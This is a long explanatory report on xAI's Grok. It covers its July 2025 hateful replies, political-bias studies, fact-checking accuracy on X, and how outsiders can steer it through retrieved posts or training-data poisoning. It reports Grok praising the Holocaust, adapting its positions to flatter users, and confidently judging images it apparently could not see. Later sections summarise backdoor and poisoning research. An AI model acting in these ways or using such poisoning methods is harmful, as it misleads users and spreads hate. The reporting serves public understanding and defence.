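Instructions can change an assistant's behaviour overnight, and the change should end when the developer removes them. In a clear case that May, @grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. Nothing in those threads invited the subject, so an instruction was the obvious explanation. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt.

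The "politically incorrect" line is a less likely cause of the July posts. It was in place for at least a day before the worst of them, and it called for substantiated claims. The old instructions fit the timing much better, although the only evidence that they were active comes from xAI.

If the posts in a thread were responsible, @grok's worst replies should appear under provocative posts and copy their tone. The Steinberg thread fits this well, and the question about a historical figure was clearly bait. But people were also baiting @grok in June, so users' posts can't explain why it went so wrong that day.

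The old instructions and the posts together explain more than either does alone. An instruction to match the tone of a thread produces a cheerful reply to a cheerful post about gardening, but it makes another racist joke more likely after a string of them, especially if the bot is also told to sound human and not worry about giving offence. In Marks and colleagues' theory, the instructions and the thread both pointed to a character who would join in.

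A change in pre-training data did not end the episode, because xAI could not have pre-trained a large model on different data in a day. The quick reversal is weaker evidence for the rest of xAI's account, since the company could have switched back to an older version of the model just as quickly. A filter on outgoing posts would also have hidden the problem whatever its cause, and the release of Grok 4 the next day made before-and-after comparisons harder.

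Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget that week that a change in training was a more likely cause than the system prompt. He was referring to the deleted "politically incorrect" line, as xAI had not yet revealed the others. He said developers should prevent hateful replies mainly in post-training, and that relying on a single prompt would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape".

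Messing's criticism still applies even if xAI's account is correct. An instruction to match the tone of a post should not be enough to make a well-trained assistant praise the Holocaust. Musk said Grok was "too compliant", which is also a weakness in training, since post-training largely determines when a model obeys and when it refuses. xAI's first statement mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved", which is hard to reconcile with its later claim that the model was not at fault.

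Less is known about what Grok's post-training rewarded. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* cites a Business Insider investigation of documents in which xAI told its human tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The documents also said that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias. They show that xAI was trying to shift Grok's politics in post-training, but not that it rewarded hatred.

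An outsider could test xAI's account by giving Grok 3 the same threads with and without the old instructions. Timoneda (2026) reports in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so it is probably too late for that test. The remaining evidence suggests that the instructions and the thread triggered the behaviour, and that they could do so because post-training was weak.

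Newer versions of Grok do better under ordinary conditions. In July 2026, Timoneda tested Grok 4.3 with scripted users who expressed sympathy for the Nazi period and then pressed it twice for a direct answer. Grok condemned Nazism every time, as did the five other systems in the study. But Timoneda did not tell the models to match the user's tone, so the test did not recreate the conditions of July 2025.

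### Does Grok share X's politics?

In December 2023, a month after Grok's launch, the researcher David Rozado gave it a series of political questionnaires and found that it leaned left. X's users had become more right-wing under Musk, which suggests that Grok did not simply absorb the platform's politics. xAI promised to make Grok more neutral.

Rozado's result is little evidence about the effect of training on posts, because X's help page stated that this first Grok had not been pre-trained on them. But it shows that Musk's ownership, live access to X and a deliberately rebellious tone were not enough to make the assistant right-wing. Questionnaires are also a crude measure. Rozado (2025) warns in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that they can be biased themselves and force answers into formats people rarely use with a chatbot.

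Ordinary readers gave a similar verdict on later versions. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of the questions, they thought nearly all the models leaned left. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article by one of the researchers, reports that raters judged Grok the most left-wing of all. The study covered major models released by late summer 2025.

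In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six chatbots and found that Grok still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its assistant, Arya, on "conservative principles", but in the same test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it trained on the same data as other chatbots or on their outputs. Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models makes training on outputs the more plausible explanation.

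### Where Grok stands to the right of other models

Other tests place Grok to the right of its competitors. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts, covering 77 kinds of writing task and 107 political issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok stood out.

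*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found the largest differences between Grok and the other models on migration, crime and gender. It scored positions on a scale where +2 matched a party that fully supported a proposal. Grok scored +1.36 on banning burqas and niqabs in public, while the others averaged +0.54. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. Grok could likewise lean left overall in the American tests and still be further right than its rivals on particular issues.

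Grokipedia, the Grok-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, also leans right of Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models compare 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. It favoured politicians on the economic right and was harsher on social liberals, whom Wikipedia tended to favour. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example where the slant lies in a few words. Wikipedia just reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's account of the signing opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

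Timoneda's experiment helps explain why such tests disagree. In its 7,500 scripted conversations, users revealed their views through small talk before asking a political question. On abortion, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85 percent of its answers. When it did take one, its average position ranged from about 4 for strongly liberal users to almost 0 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A test that counts refusals as neutral would therefore make Grok look moderate.

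Grok's answers to the same scripts changed between versions. In February 2026, when Grok 3 was still available to developers, its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2. By July, Grok 4.3's answers to the same users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, though its answers still moved towards conservative users. Most of the difference between versions disappears if refusals are counted as neutral, because the averages are then 5.10 and 4.72. Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended the change.

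Grok 4.3 also adapted to users on climate change. When asked without any small talk, it scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus. With strongly sceptical users it scored 6.8, and it took the sceptics' side outright in about a quarter of its answers to them. None of the other five systems averaged below 9.4 with the same users. Even on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, Grok's answers followed the user's taste more closely than any other system's. Some of what looks like a political leaning may therefore be a strong tendency to agree. Musk complained about the same tendency in 2025.

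Although some recent tests find Grok unusually partisan, the evaluation company Vetto ranked Grok 4.3 the most neutral of five models across 54 election scenarios. It passed 72 percent of its runs, compared with 57 percent for the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8. A test's wording can also change its result. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 and a small OpenAI model both gave more one-sided answers to prompts built from fixed templates than to prompts written by a model.

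Tone depends on settings too. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) compared how chatbots, including the older Grok-2 Mini with and without its "Fun Mode", handled conspiracy theories. The ordinary version often countered the theories with facts, though it also tended to treat both sides as credible. In Fun Mode, it treated both sides as credible more consistently, and often joked about serious subjects or played down the concerns. This is good evidence that a developer can change an assistant's manner considerably while still selling it as the same model.

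### The developer interface and the public product

Most of these results come from the developers' services for programmers, not from the products most people use. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US midterm races, three times each. Convovo told the models to give one name without hedging, and both could search the web. Grok named a major-party candidate in 1,038 answers and chose the Republican in 952 of them, or 92 percent. GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers that named a major-party candidate, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

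When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, which largely hid its preference. Because Convovo changed two things at once, the result does not show that search caused the slant. With search on, X was among the sources in 41 percent of Grok's answers and a Christian conservative voter guide was in 39 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

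The consumer apps for both Grok and ChatGPT refused the original question. Instructions may explain some of the difference. A 2025 system prompt for Grok 4, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question. Programmers normally write their own system prompt and need not include such a line. But *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, later used simple prompts to get the apps to recommend candidates, and that their choices largely matched the earlier ones.

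Neither Convovo nor Timoneda tested @grok's public replies on X. There, @grok may use a different model and system prompt, and other people's posts surround the question. A fair comparison would put the same questions to @grok and the developer version on the same day, with and without a heated thread above them.

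## What happens when the assistant reads posts live to answer questions?

Live access to X lets @grok answer within about a minute, often about posts that nobody else has checked. Grok does well on news questions when it can find a reliable article. It is much less dependable with pictures and video, and in the first hours of a breaking story, when people most want a quick answer.

### From question to public reply

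Suppose at 8:20 someone replies to the woman's post about the Harbour Street bridge with "@grok is this true?" xAI's *X Search* is the best public guide to what happens next. It describes the search tool the company sells to programmers, and the version @grok uses may differ in its details.

A user who tags @grok may get no answer. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that @grok replied to about 62 percent of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025.

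If @grok does respond, the model first has to identify what "this" refers to. Calling the woman's whole post "true" or "false" would be misleading, because the bridge is closed but has no crack.

According to X's help page, Grok then decides whether to search public posts, the web or neither. For news this recent, it needs to search.

On X, the model can search for keywords, search by meaning, look up users, or fetch a post with the thread around it. It writes its own queries and can run several. A search for "bridge crack" will mostly find people repeating the rumour, while one for "Harbour Street inspection" might find the council's announcement. The model can also write a query that favours one side, as Grok 4 did in July 2025 when it looked up Musk's opinions on contested subjects.

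Keyword results come sorted by "Top" or "Latest". The guide doesn't explain how xAI calculates "Top", but it probably takes popularity into account, which would rank the more dramatic story about the crack higher. Sorting by "Latest" brings in new posts that nobody has had time to challenge, including any that someone planted for Grok to find.

The software then adds the results to the model's input. In one example in the guide, two searches returned 44 posts. Many posts in such a search may repeat a single source, and a model can mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose the odds of a crack start at 1 to 1, and a witness is three times as likely to report a crack if there is one as if there isn't. Reports from three independent witnesses would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. If two of them only copied the first, the odds should be 3 to 1.

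The developer tool ignores images and videos in the posts it finds unless the programmer enables them, so the model may receive only the text. A photograph of a sign reading "routine inspection" would not help a model that received only the caption.

Even when the model retrieves the right posts, it may misread one, merge two stories or add a detail that isn't in them. X warns users that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information". Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging @grok in the last week of August 2025, too many for staff to check every reply before it appeared.

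The reply then appears publicly in the thread. If the council explains the closure at 9:00, @grok can give the next person a better answer, but the 8:20 reply stays up unless someone deletes it.

### Which sources Grok cites

Grok cites X heavily. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 chatbot conversations that users had shared through public links. Of the 14,415 conversations with Grok, 57 percent cited sources. They contained 40,624 references to X, more than three times the 12,507 to Wikipedia. Most of the other leading sources were established news organisations, such as the New York Times and the Guardian.

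Perplexity, an AI search service, had a different pattern. About 49 percent of its 17,305 conversations cited sources. English Wikipedia had the most references, at 2,919, followed by Reddit with 1,642 and the US National Institutes of Health with 1,339.

The figures for Grok don't show that most of its references were to X. Yan and colleagues counted references by website, so all X posts are counted together while news coverage is divided among many publishers. A few conversations may also account for much of the total. References to X and Wikipedia alone average more than six per Grok conversation with sources, although they report that Grok typically cited fewer than five sources.

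The sample isn't typical of all use, either, because people choose which conversations to share and probably favour ones they find useful or impressive. The Grok links came from Grok's website, so the dataset excludes @grok's public replies.

Grok's choice of sources depends on the question. Before Germany's 2025 election, Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked Grok-2 about the vote. CJR's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* reports that most of the sources Grok cited were official websites or mainstream news organisations. Adami saw no clear pattern in the X posts it cited. Some were popular and others obscure, and they did not favour any viewpoint.

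In public threads, readers often can't tell what an answer relies on. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) used an AI model to classify @grok's replies to people who wanted a post checked. Only 30.4 percent of the replies linked to a source or named one. Another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 percent offered no evidence. A vague reference such as "reports confirm a crack" could mean an engineer's statement or three copies of the same post.

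### What people ask, and who else has checked

Most people who tag @grok want information. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025. About 37 percent of the requests sought general information, and 18 percent asked @grok to verify something. Another 12.5 percent invited it into a debate, and 10 percent were jokes or requests for humour. Four out of five requests were replies in existing threads.

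Fact-checking requests made up a slightly higher share, 21.7 percent, of Mei and colleagues' sample from that autumn. In nearly 19 percent of the interactions, a user sought support for an argument, and some interactions fell into both groups. Mei and colleagues saw little sign of @grok simply agreeing with users, and it often defended its answers when challenged. Timoneda's later tests found the opposite tendency in Grok 4.3, but those tests used the developer service rather than public threads.

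Community Notes covers few of the posts that people ask @grok about. Of the 69,157 such posts that Bobek and colleagues identified, 4.9 percent received a note, and most of those notes never became visible. Even among posts that users wanted verified, 10 percent received a note and only 2.2 percent received one that X displayed.

The two systems also seem to work separately. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of @grok requests about a post and its chance of getting a displayed note, after controlling for the post's popularity, subject and other features.

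Wack and Warren found a similar gap in newer data. They took a 10 percent sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". After excluding deleted posts and replies, they had 29,294 posts that users had questioned. By October, 84.4 percent of these still had no Community Note, and X was displaying a note on only 3.3 percent.

@grok's median reply time was 59 seconds, whereas the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked @grok about the post. Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, only 55 had one before that first question.

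A fast reply helps less when people ask late. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median request for verification came about six hours after the post. Even a reply that takes a minute may therefore arrive after most of the post's readers have seen it and left.

@grok can also reassure someone who doubts a true post. Among the questioned posts that received a clear true or false verdict, it judged 51.4 percent to be true. Community Notes contributors can write that a post is accurate, but X does not display such notes to ordinary readers. If other residents accuse the woman of inventing the bridge closure, @grok could confirm the closure to them, but X would not show them a note confirming it.

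These verdicts are Grok's own, so they don't establish how many of the posts were true. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search-based model judge 600 cases. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. Grok is therefore unlikely to have been answering at random, though two systems that search the same web can make the same mistake.

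### How often the answers are right

In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of fact-checking requests on X in 2025, @grok's ratings of 100 posts matched those of professional fact-checkers only 54.5 percent of the time. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another too, with their ratings matching 64.0 percent of the time.

A September 2026 version of that research, which Wack and Warren summarise, used 188 posts and three fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent).

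However, the percentage measures agreement rather than accuracy, and it doesn't show how serious each disagreement is. Two fact-checkers might disagree about whether an exaggerated post is false or only misleading. Grok might disagree with both because it has invented a fact, which is a worse error. The result also concerns Grok-3, which is now several versions old.

In an earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok they reached through the developer service agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public @grok account did. Tests through that service may therefore make @grok look better than it is.

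Grok scored much higher on questions about the day's news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. Researchers wrote the questions each day from new BBC stories in six languages. Grok 4 answered 95.0 percent correctly, just behind the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at 95.6 percent.

The researchers also wrote questions with a false detail built in, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70.0 percent, still the best result in the group, while GPT-5 scored 19.0 percent. Grok explicitly identified only 59 percent of the false details but often found the right facts anyway. A user on X might ask "Who found the crack in Harbour Street bridge?" when the bridge has no crack, and a reply that only names the inspector would leave the rumour uncorrected.

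More of the wrong answers came from searching than from reasoning. Across all six chatbots, 38.8 percent of wrong answers came from failing to find relevant material, and 32.7 percent from using a related source with different facts. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always answered correctly.

These scores are probably higher than users would get in practice. In a separate test without multiple-choice options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points. The source paper, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), also calls the BBC a best case for retrieval because search engines index it well. A local rumour on X may have no matching article. Every chatbot in the study did worst in Hindi.

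Grok was bad at citing sources in early 2025. CJR gave Grok-3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked it to identify each article and link to it. Grok-3 never declined to answer, but it identified the right article only 21 percent of the time, and 102 of its links led to error pages. CJR ran this test the week xAI released Grok-3, so the results are weak evidence about the links in Grok 4.7's answers.

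### Trouble with pictures and video

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been running a trial since February 2026. Just before publishing each fact-check, its staff ask Grok 4, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, and Grok was involved in 26 of them. Of those 26, 22 concerned pictures or video. For example, Grok treated an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real, and identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as one in Tel Aviv.

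Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so its results don't give an error rate. OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which may have put the chatbots at a disadvantage. Since xAI's search tool ignores images by default, Grok may have been judging pictures it could not see. If so, it should have declined to judge them, and a user who received a confident answer would have no way of knowing that Grok had not seen the picture.

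Publishing a correction often helped. After Full Fact's articles appeared, Grok used them to reverse its answers about the ambulances and several other images. It also withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

Disputes about whether an image or video was genuine made up 5 percent of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data. The true share is probably higher, because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" but not "is this real", which people might well ask about a picture.

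### When the news is still breaking

Grok can give different answers about the same post. During the Israel-Iran war in June 2025, an AI-generated video that purported to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins drew more than 6.8 million views on X. Users tagged @grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies, according to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

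Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of @grok's replies about a video confirmed that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. @grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited text that was not in the video.

Retrieval worked well here once there was a correction to find. The earliest sign of the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and @grok was citing it by 2:40. It then used the note 67 times to reject the video, though some replies still called the footage real.

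Accurate news can also mislead the model. When users asked about another AI-generated video that showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, @grok cited real reports of Iranian strikes from outlets such as CNN and concluded that the footage was authentic. The reports confirmed that strikes had happened, but not that the video showed them.

In April 2024, Grok produced a false story without any user asking a question. X was using it to write headlines and summaries for trending topics, based on popular posts. According to CJR, Grok wrote in one headline that Iran had hit Tel Aviv "with heavy missiles". No such attack had taken place, though Iran did launch missiles and drones at Israel later that month.

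Grok probably erred by treating a surge of posts as evidence of an event. A summary can accurately describe what people are posting and still be false as news. Another Grok summary reported that the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of throwing bricks at houses in Sacramento. In basketball slang, a brick is a badly missed shot, and the story seems to have started as a joke.

Grok made a more harmful error after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah on 10 September 2025. The authorities did not name a suspect for nearly two days, and in the meantime users guessed who it was. CBS News found ten posts in which Grok identified the wrong man before officials named the person they later charged. @grok eventually acknowledged the mistake, but by then other posts were circulating with the wrong man's name and face.

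The authorities had not released the suspect's name in those first hours, so no search could have found it, and the right answer was that nobody had been publicly identified. An assistant that treats its search results as a list of candidate answers will tend to pick one, and here any name it picked could expose an innocent person to threats.

@grok can decline to confirm an unverified claim. During the same days in June 2025, users asked it whether an Iranian general was an Israeli agent who had escaped to Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of @grok's replies and found that it consistently said it could not verify the story. It is unclear why @grok was so careful about this story but so erratic about the airport video.

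Breaking news is hard for other assistants too. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on research by Wack that found more errors when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. Those conditions are common in the first hour after a shooting or an air strike, and an assistant that relies heavily on posts is especially exposed to them.

### How far the replies travel

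A typical @grok reply reaches very few people. Half of the replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, compared with a median of 39,304 for the posts that started the threads. Most readers of a false post will therefore not see @grok's reply, whether it is right or wrong. A displayed Community Note is much more visible because it appears directly under the post.

The total audience is still large. @grok published about 13,000 replies an hour on average during the study, or about 2.2 million a week. They averaged 147 views each, far above the median because a few replies spread widely. That works out to roughly 320 million views a week, so even a low error rate would expose people to many false statements.

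The answers can also change what readers believe. In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that Grok had written the fact-check, but not when they knew that Perplexity had.

Without @grok, many posts would realistically go unchecked. A user who wants to know about the bridge at 8:20 is better off with an answer that reports the closure and calls the crack unconfirmed than with a note that may never come. But this benefit depends on @grok saying what is uncertain, and the airport replies show that it doesn't always do that.

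@grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the trend before @grok's launch to project Community Notes activity in a working paper. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection. Other changes on X could have contributed to the shortfall. But if people do ask @grok instead of writing notes, @grok will have fewer corrections like those that improved its answers about the airport video.

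## Can outsiders steer the assistant by what they post?

Outsiders can steer Grok most easily through the posts it retrieves when answering a question. A handful of posts may change an answer within minutes if few people have written about the subject, though the effect usually ends once better sources appear. Changing the model through its training data takes much longer, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. Researchers have planted narrow behaviours in models with surprisingly little text, but broad beliefs are probably harder to shift, and post-training can remove much of the effect.

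### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to talk like a young American and learn from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users had got it to praise Hitler and abuse women, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts involved no learning, because Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), blaming "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitting that Microsoft had failed to prepare for it.

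xAI can suspend X accounts that bait Grok, and it can look for signs of coordination that outsiders never see, such as many accounts logging in from one device. Microsoft could edit Tay or switch it off, but it couldn't suspend the accounts baiting Tay because it didn't own Twitter.

Talking to Grok also doesn't change its weights unless xAI later trains on the conversation. Users who baited @grok into ugly replies in July 2025 affected those threads, but that alone didn't change the model.

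### What it costs to reach the model

Anyone with an X account can publish text that Grok might read, and one person can run many accounts. X suspends many of these accounts, but their owner can use the rest to post reworded copies of a claim to get past deduplication.

The size of the training corpus gives it some protection. If a network published a million posts of 30 tokens each, and all of them entered a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0003 percent of it. xAI's filters would probably remove some of them, and post-training might weaken whatever the model had learned from the rest.

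The volume of posts on X does much less to protect live search. If only five people have posted about a village council's plan to sell a playing field, 15 fake accounts could supply three-quarters of the posts that a search finds. The other 350 million posts that day don't dilute the fake ones, because the search looks for posts about the playing field and those are about other subjects.

### How few documents can plant a behaviour

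Earlier research on data poisoning usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so larger corpora would be safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

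The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

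The researchers detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average prediction penalty per token. An average penalty of 3.9 gives a perplexity of about 50. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

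A larger corpus may offer little protection because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. If the trigger phrase never appears in the clean text, that text also contains nothing to contradict the backdoor.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, much longer than typical posts, so 250 of them contained as much text as 14,000 posts of 30 tokens. X's paying subscribers can write posts that long, but the study did not test whether 250 short posts would work.

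Anthropic points out in its summary of the study that attackers have mainly struggled to get their chosen text into a training set, rather than to produce enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. Getting text into the training data is easier with Grok 4.5, because xAI has confirmed that it pre-trained the model on X posts, and anyone can post on X.

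The implanted behaviour was also fairly harmless. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour. They did not test whether either backdoor would persist through realistic post-training.

The researchers planted a more dangerous behaviour during fine-tuning by teaching Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This could matter for Grok because X's terms allow xAI to fine-tune on users' conversations with Grok, and an attacker can write the user's side of a conversation. xAI has not disclosed how it screens these conversations.

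The constant number may not apply to every kind of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that models' sensitivity to gibberish and language switching depended on their size and on how far training had progressed. But it measured how well the models predicted clean text, not whether a trigger worked, so the two results don't conflict.

### What survives post-training

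In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether behaviours planted during pre-training last after a model is turned into an assistant. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned, then turned the models into assistants with supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred responses.

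| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Measurable after post-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing the text of its prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish attack still worked when the poison was only 0.001 percent of the data. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker may need an even smaller share for a simple backdoor.

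In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 10 billion tokens, or about 330 million posts of 30 tokens each, which is nearly a full day of activity on X. At 0.001 percent, an attacker would need 3.3 million posts. A network of 200,000 accounts, the size of one that X took down in August 2026, could write that many with about 17 posts per account, but it would still have to avoid suspension and get its posts through xAI's filters.

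Planted preferences are more worrying than gibberish in one respect, because they need no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. But Zhang and colleagues planted only narrow ones, such as preferring HP printers to Epson or believing that California is larger than Texas.

### Why a broad belief is harder to change

A belief such as "vaccines are dangerous" would have to compete with a great deal of text that contradicts it and affect answers to many questions the attacker had not anticipated. The experiments don't measure that directly, but they show that even narrow beliefs can be shallow or fade.

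In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to a new sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

With 0.1 percent of its training data poisoned, the largest model tested (1.3 billion parameters) favoured the attacker's choice 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced these figures to 54.0 and 51.3 percent, removing most of the effect even though the fine-tuning data did not target it. The smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40 percent of its shift toward the attacker's choice after fine-tuning.

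The format of the planted text also mattered, since text without labels marking the question and the answer left no measurable effect in the largest model after fine-tuning. Ordinary posts lack these labels, but a thread in which someone questions @grok has a similar structure.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training corpus. They simulated comments on ordinary websites and ran the pages through an open developer's filters. Of the pages they examined, 3.4 percent had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13 percent per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus.

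Posts on X avoid the first two obstacles because X can share them with xAI directly. The number that would survive xAI's filters is unknown. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text, but this may protect only partly against attacks. In a further test, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies.

### Training on a real rumour

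*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind over fires, but only 24 had been charged with deliberately lighting them.

The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, mixed with other text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, then asked every copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. In 15 of 36 answers, the copy trained on the misleading posts asserted that police had made arson arrests. The copy trained on corrected posts did so in three of 36 answers, and the copy trained on neutral text in one of 36.

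The model often stopped giving the inflated figure of 183 but still repeated the rumour. A fact-checker who tested only for that number could wrongly conclude that the rumour had gone.

The posts made up 1.76 percent of the training text, which is a large share. A single rumour is unlikely to come close to that share of Grok's pre-training corpus, but one that dominated the week's posts could make up a noticeable share of a small update on recent posts.

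Tian and Rizoiu also tested how strongly training on a false fact affects a model. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements of each false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked to complete a sentence about the capital, the models preferred the false answer at least 95.8 percent of the time.

In a game that followed, a simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with models trained on false statements than with models trained on true ones. The models trained on false statements had learned to complete the sentence but did not apply the false fact consistently.

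But their answers became less reliable in other ways. Google's Gemma 2 picked the correct capital in 61.7 percent of games, compared with 88.1 percent after training on true statements. Many of the extra mistakes were cities the training had never named as the capital. When the program mixes answers based on the true and false claims, it can end up choosing a third city, so planted falsehoods may cause errors that nobody would trace back to them.

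### State media in live answers

Propagandists can reach a chatbot's users without influencing its training if the chatbot cites their material. For *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. About 18 percent of the 300 answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, including media under EU sanctions.

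Neutral questions led to citations of Russian sources 11 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for questions with a pro-Russian slant and 24 percent for requests for material supporting a pro-Russian claim. Grok, however, cited about as many Russian sources for each kind of question. Russian sources appeared in 40 percent of its answers about Ukrainian military recruitment but in none of its answers about war crimes or refugees. These differences between subjects are rough because there were only 15 answers per subject.

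Grok was also the only one of the four to cite individual X posts. Some of the posts were by journalists at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and others were by influencers who often amplify RT's content. The investigation did not count the influencers as state sources, so its figures may understate how much Kremlin-friendly material Grok used. A developer can block RT's website fairly easily, but will have a harder time catching the same story when a sympathetic user retells it on X.

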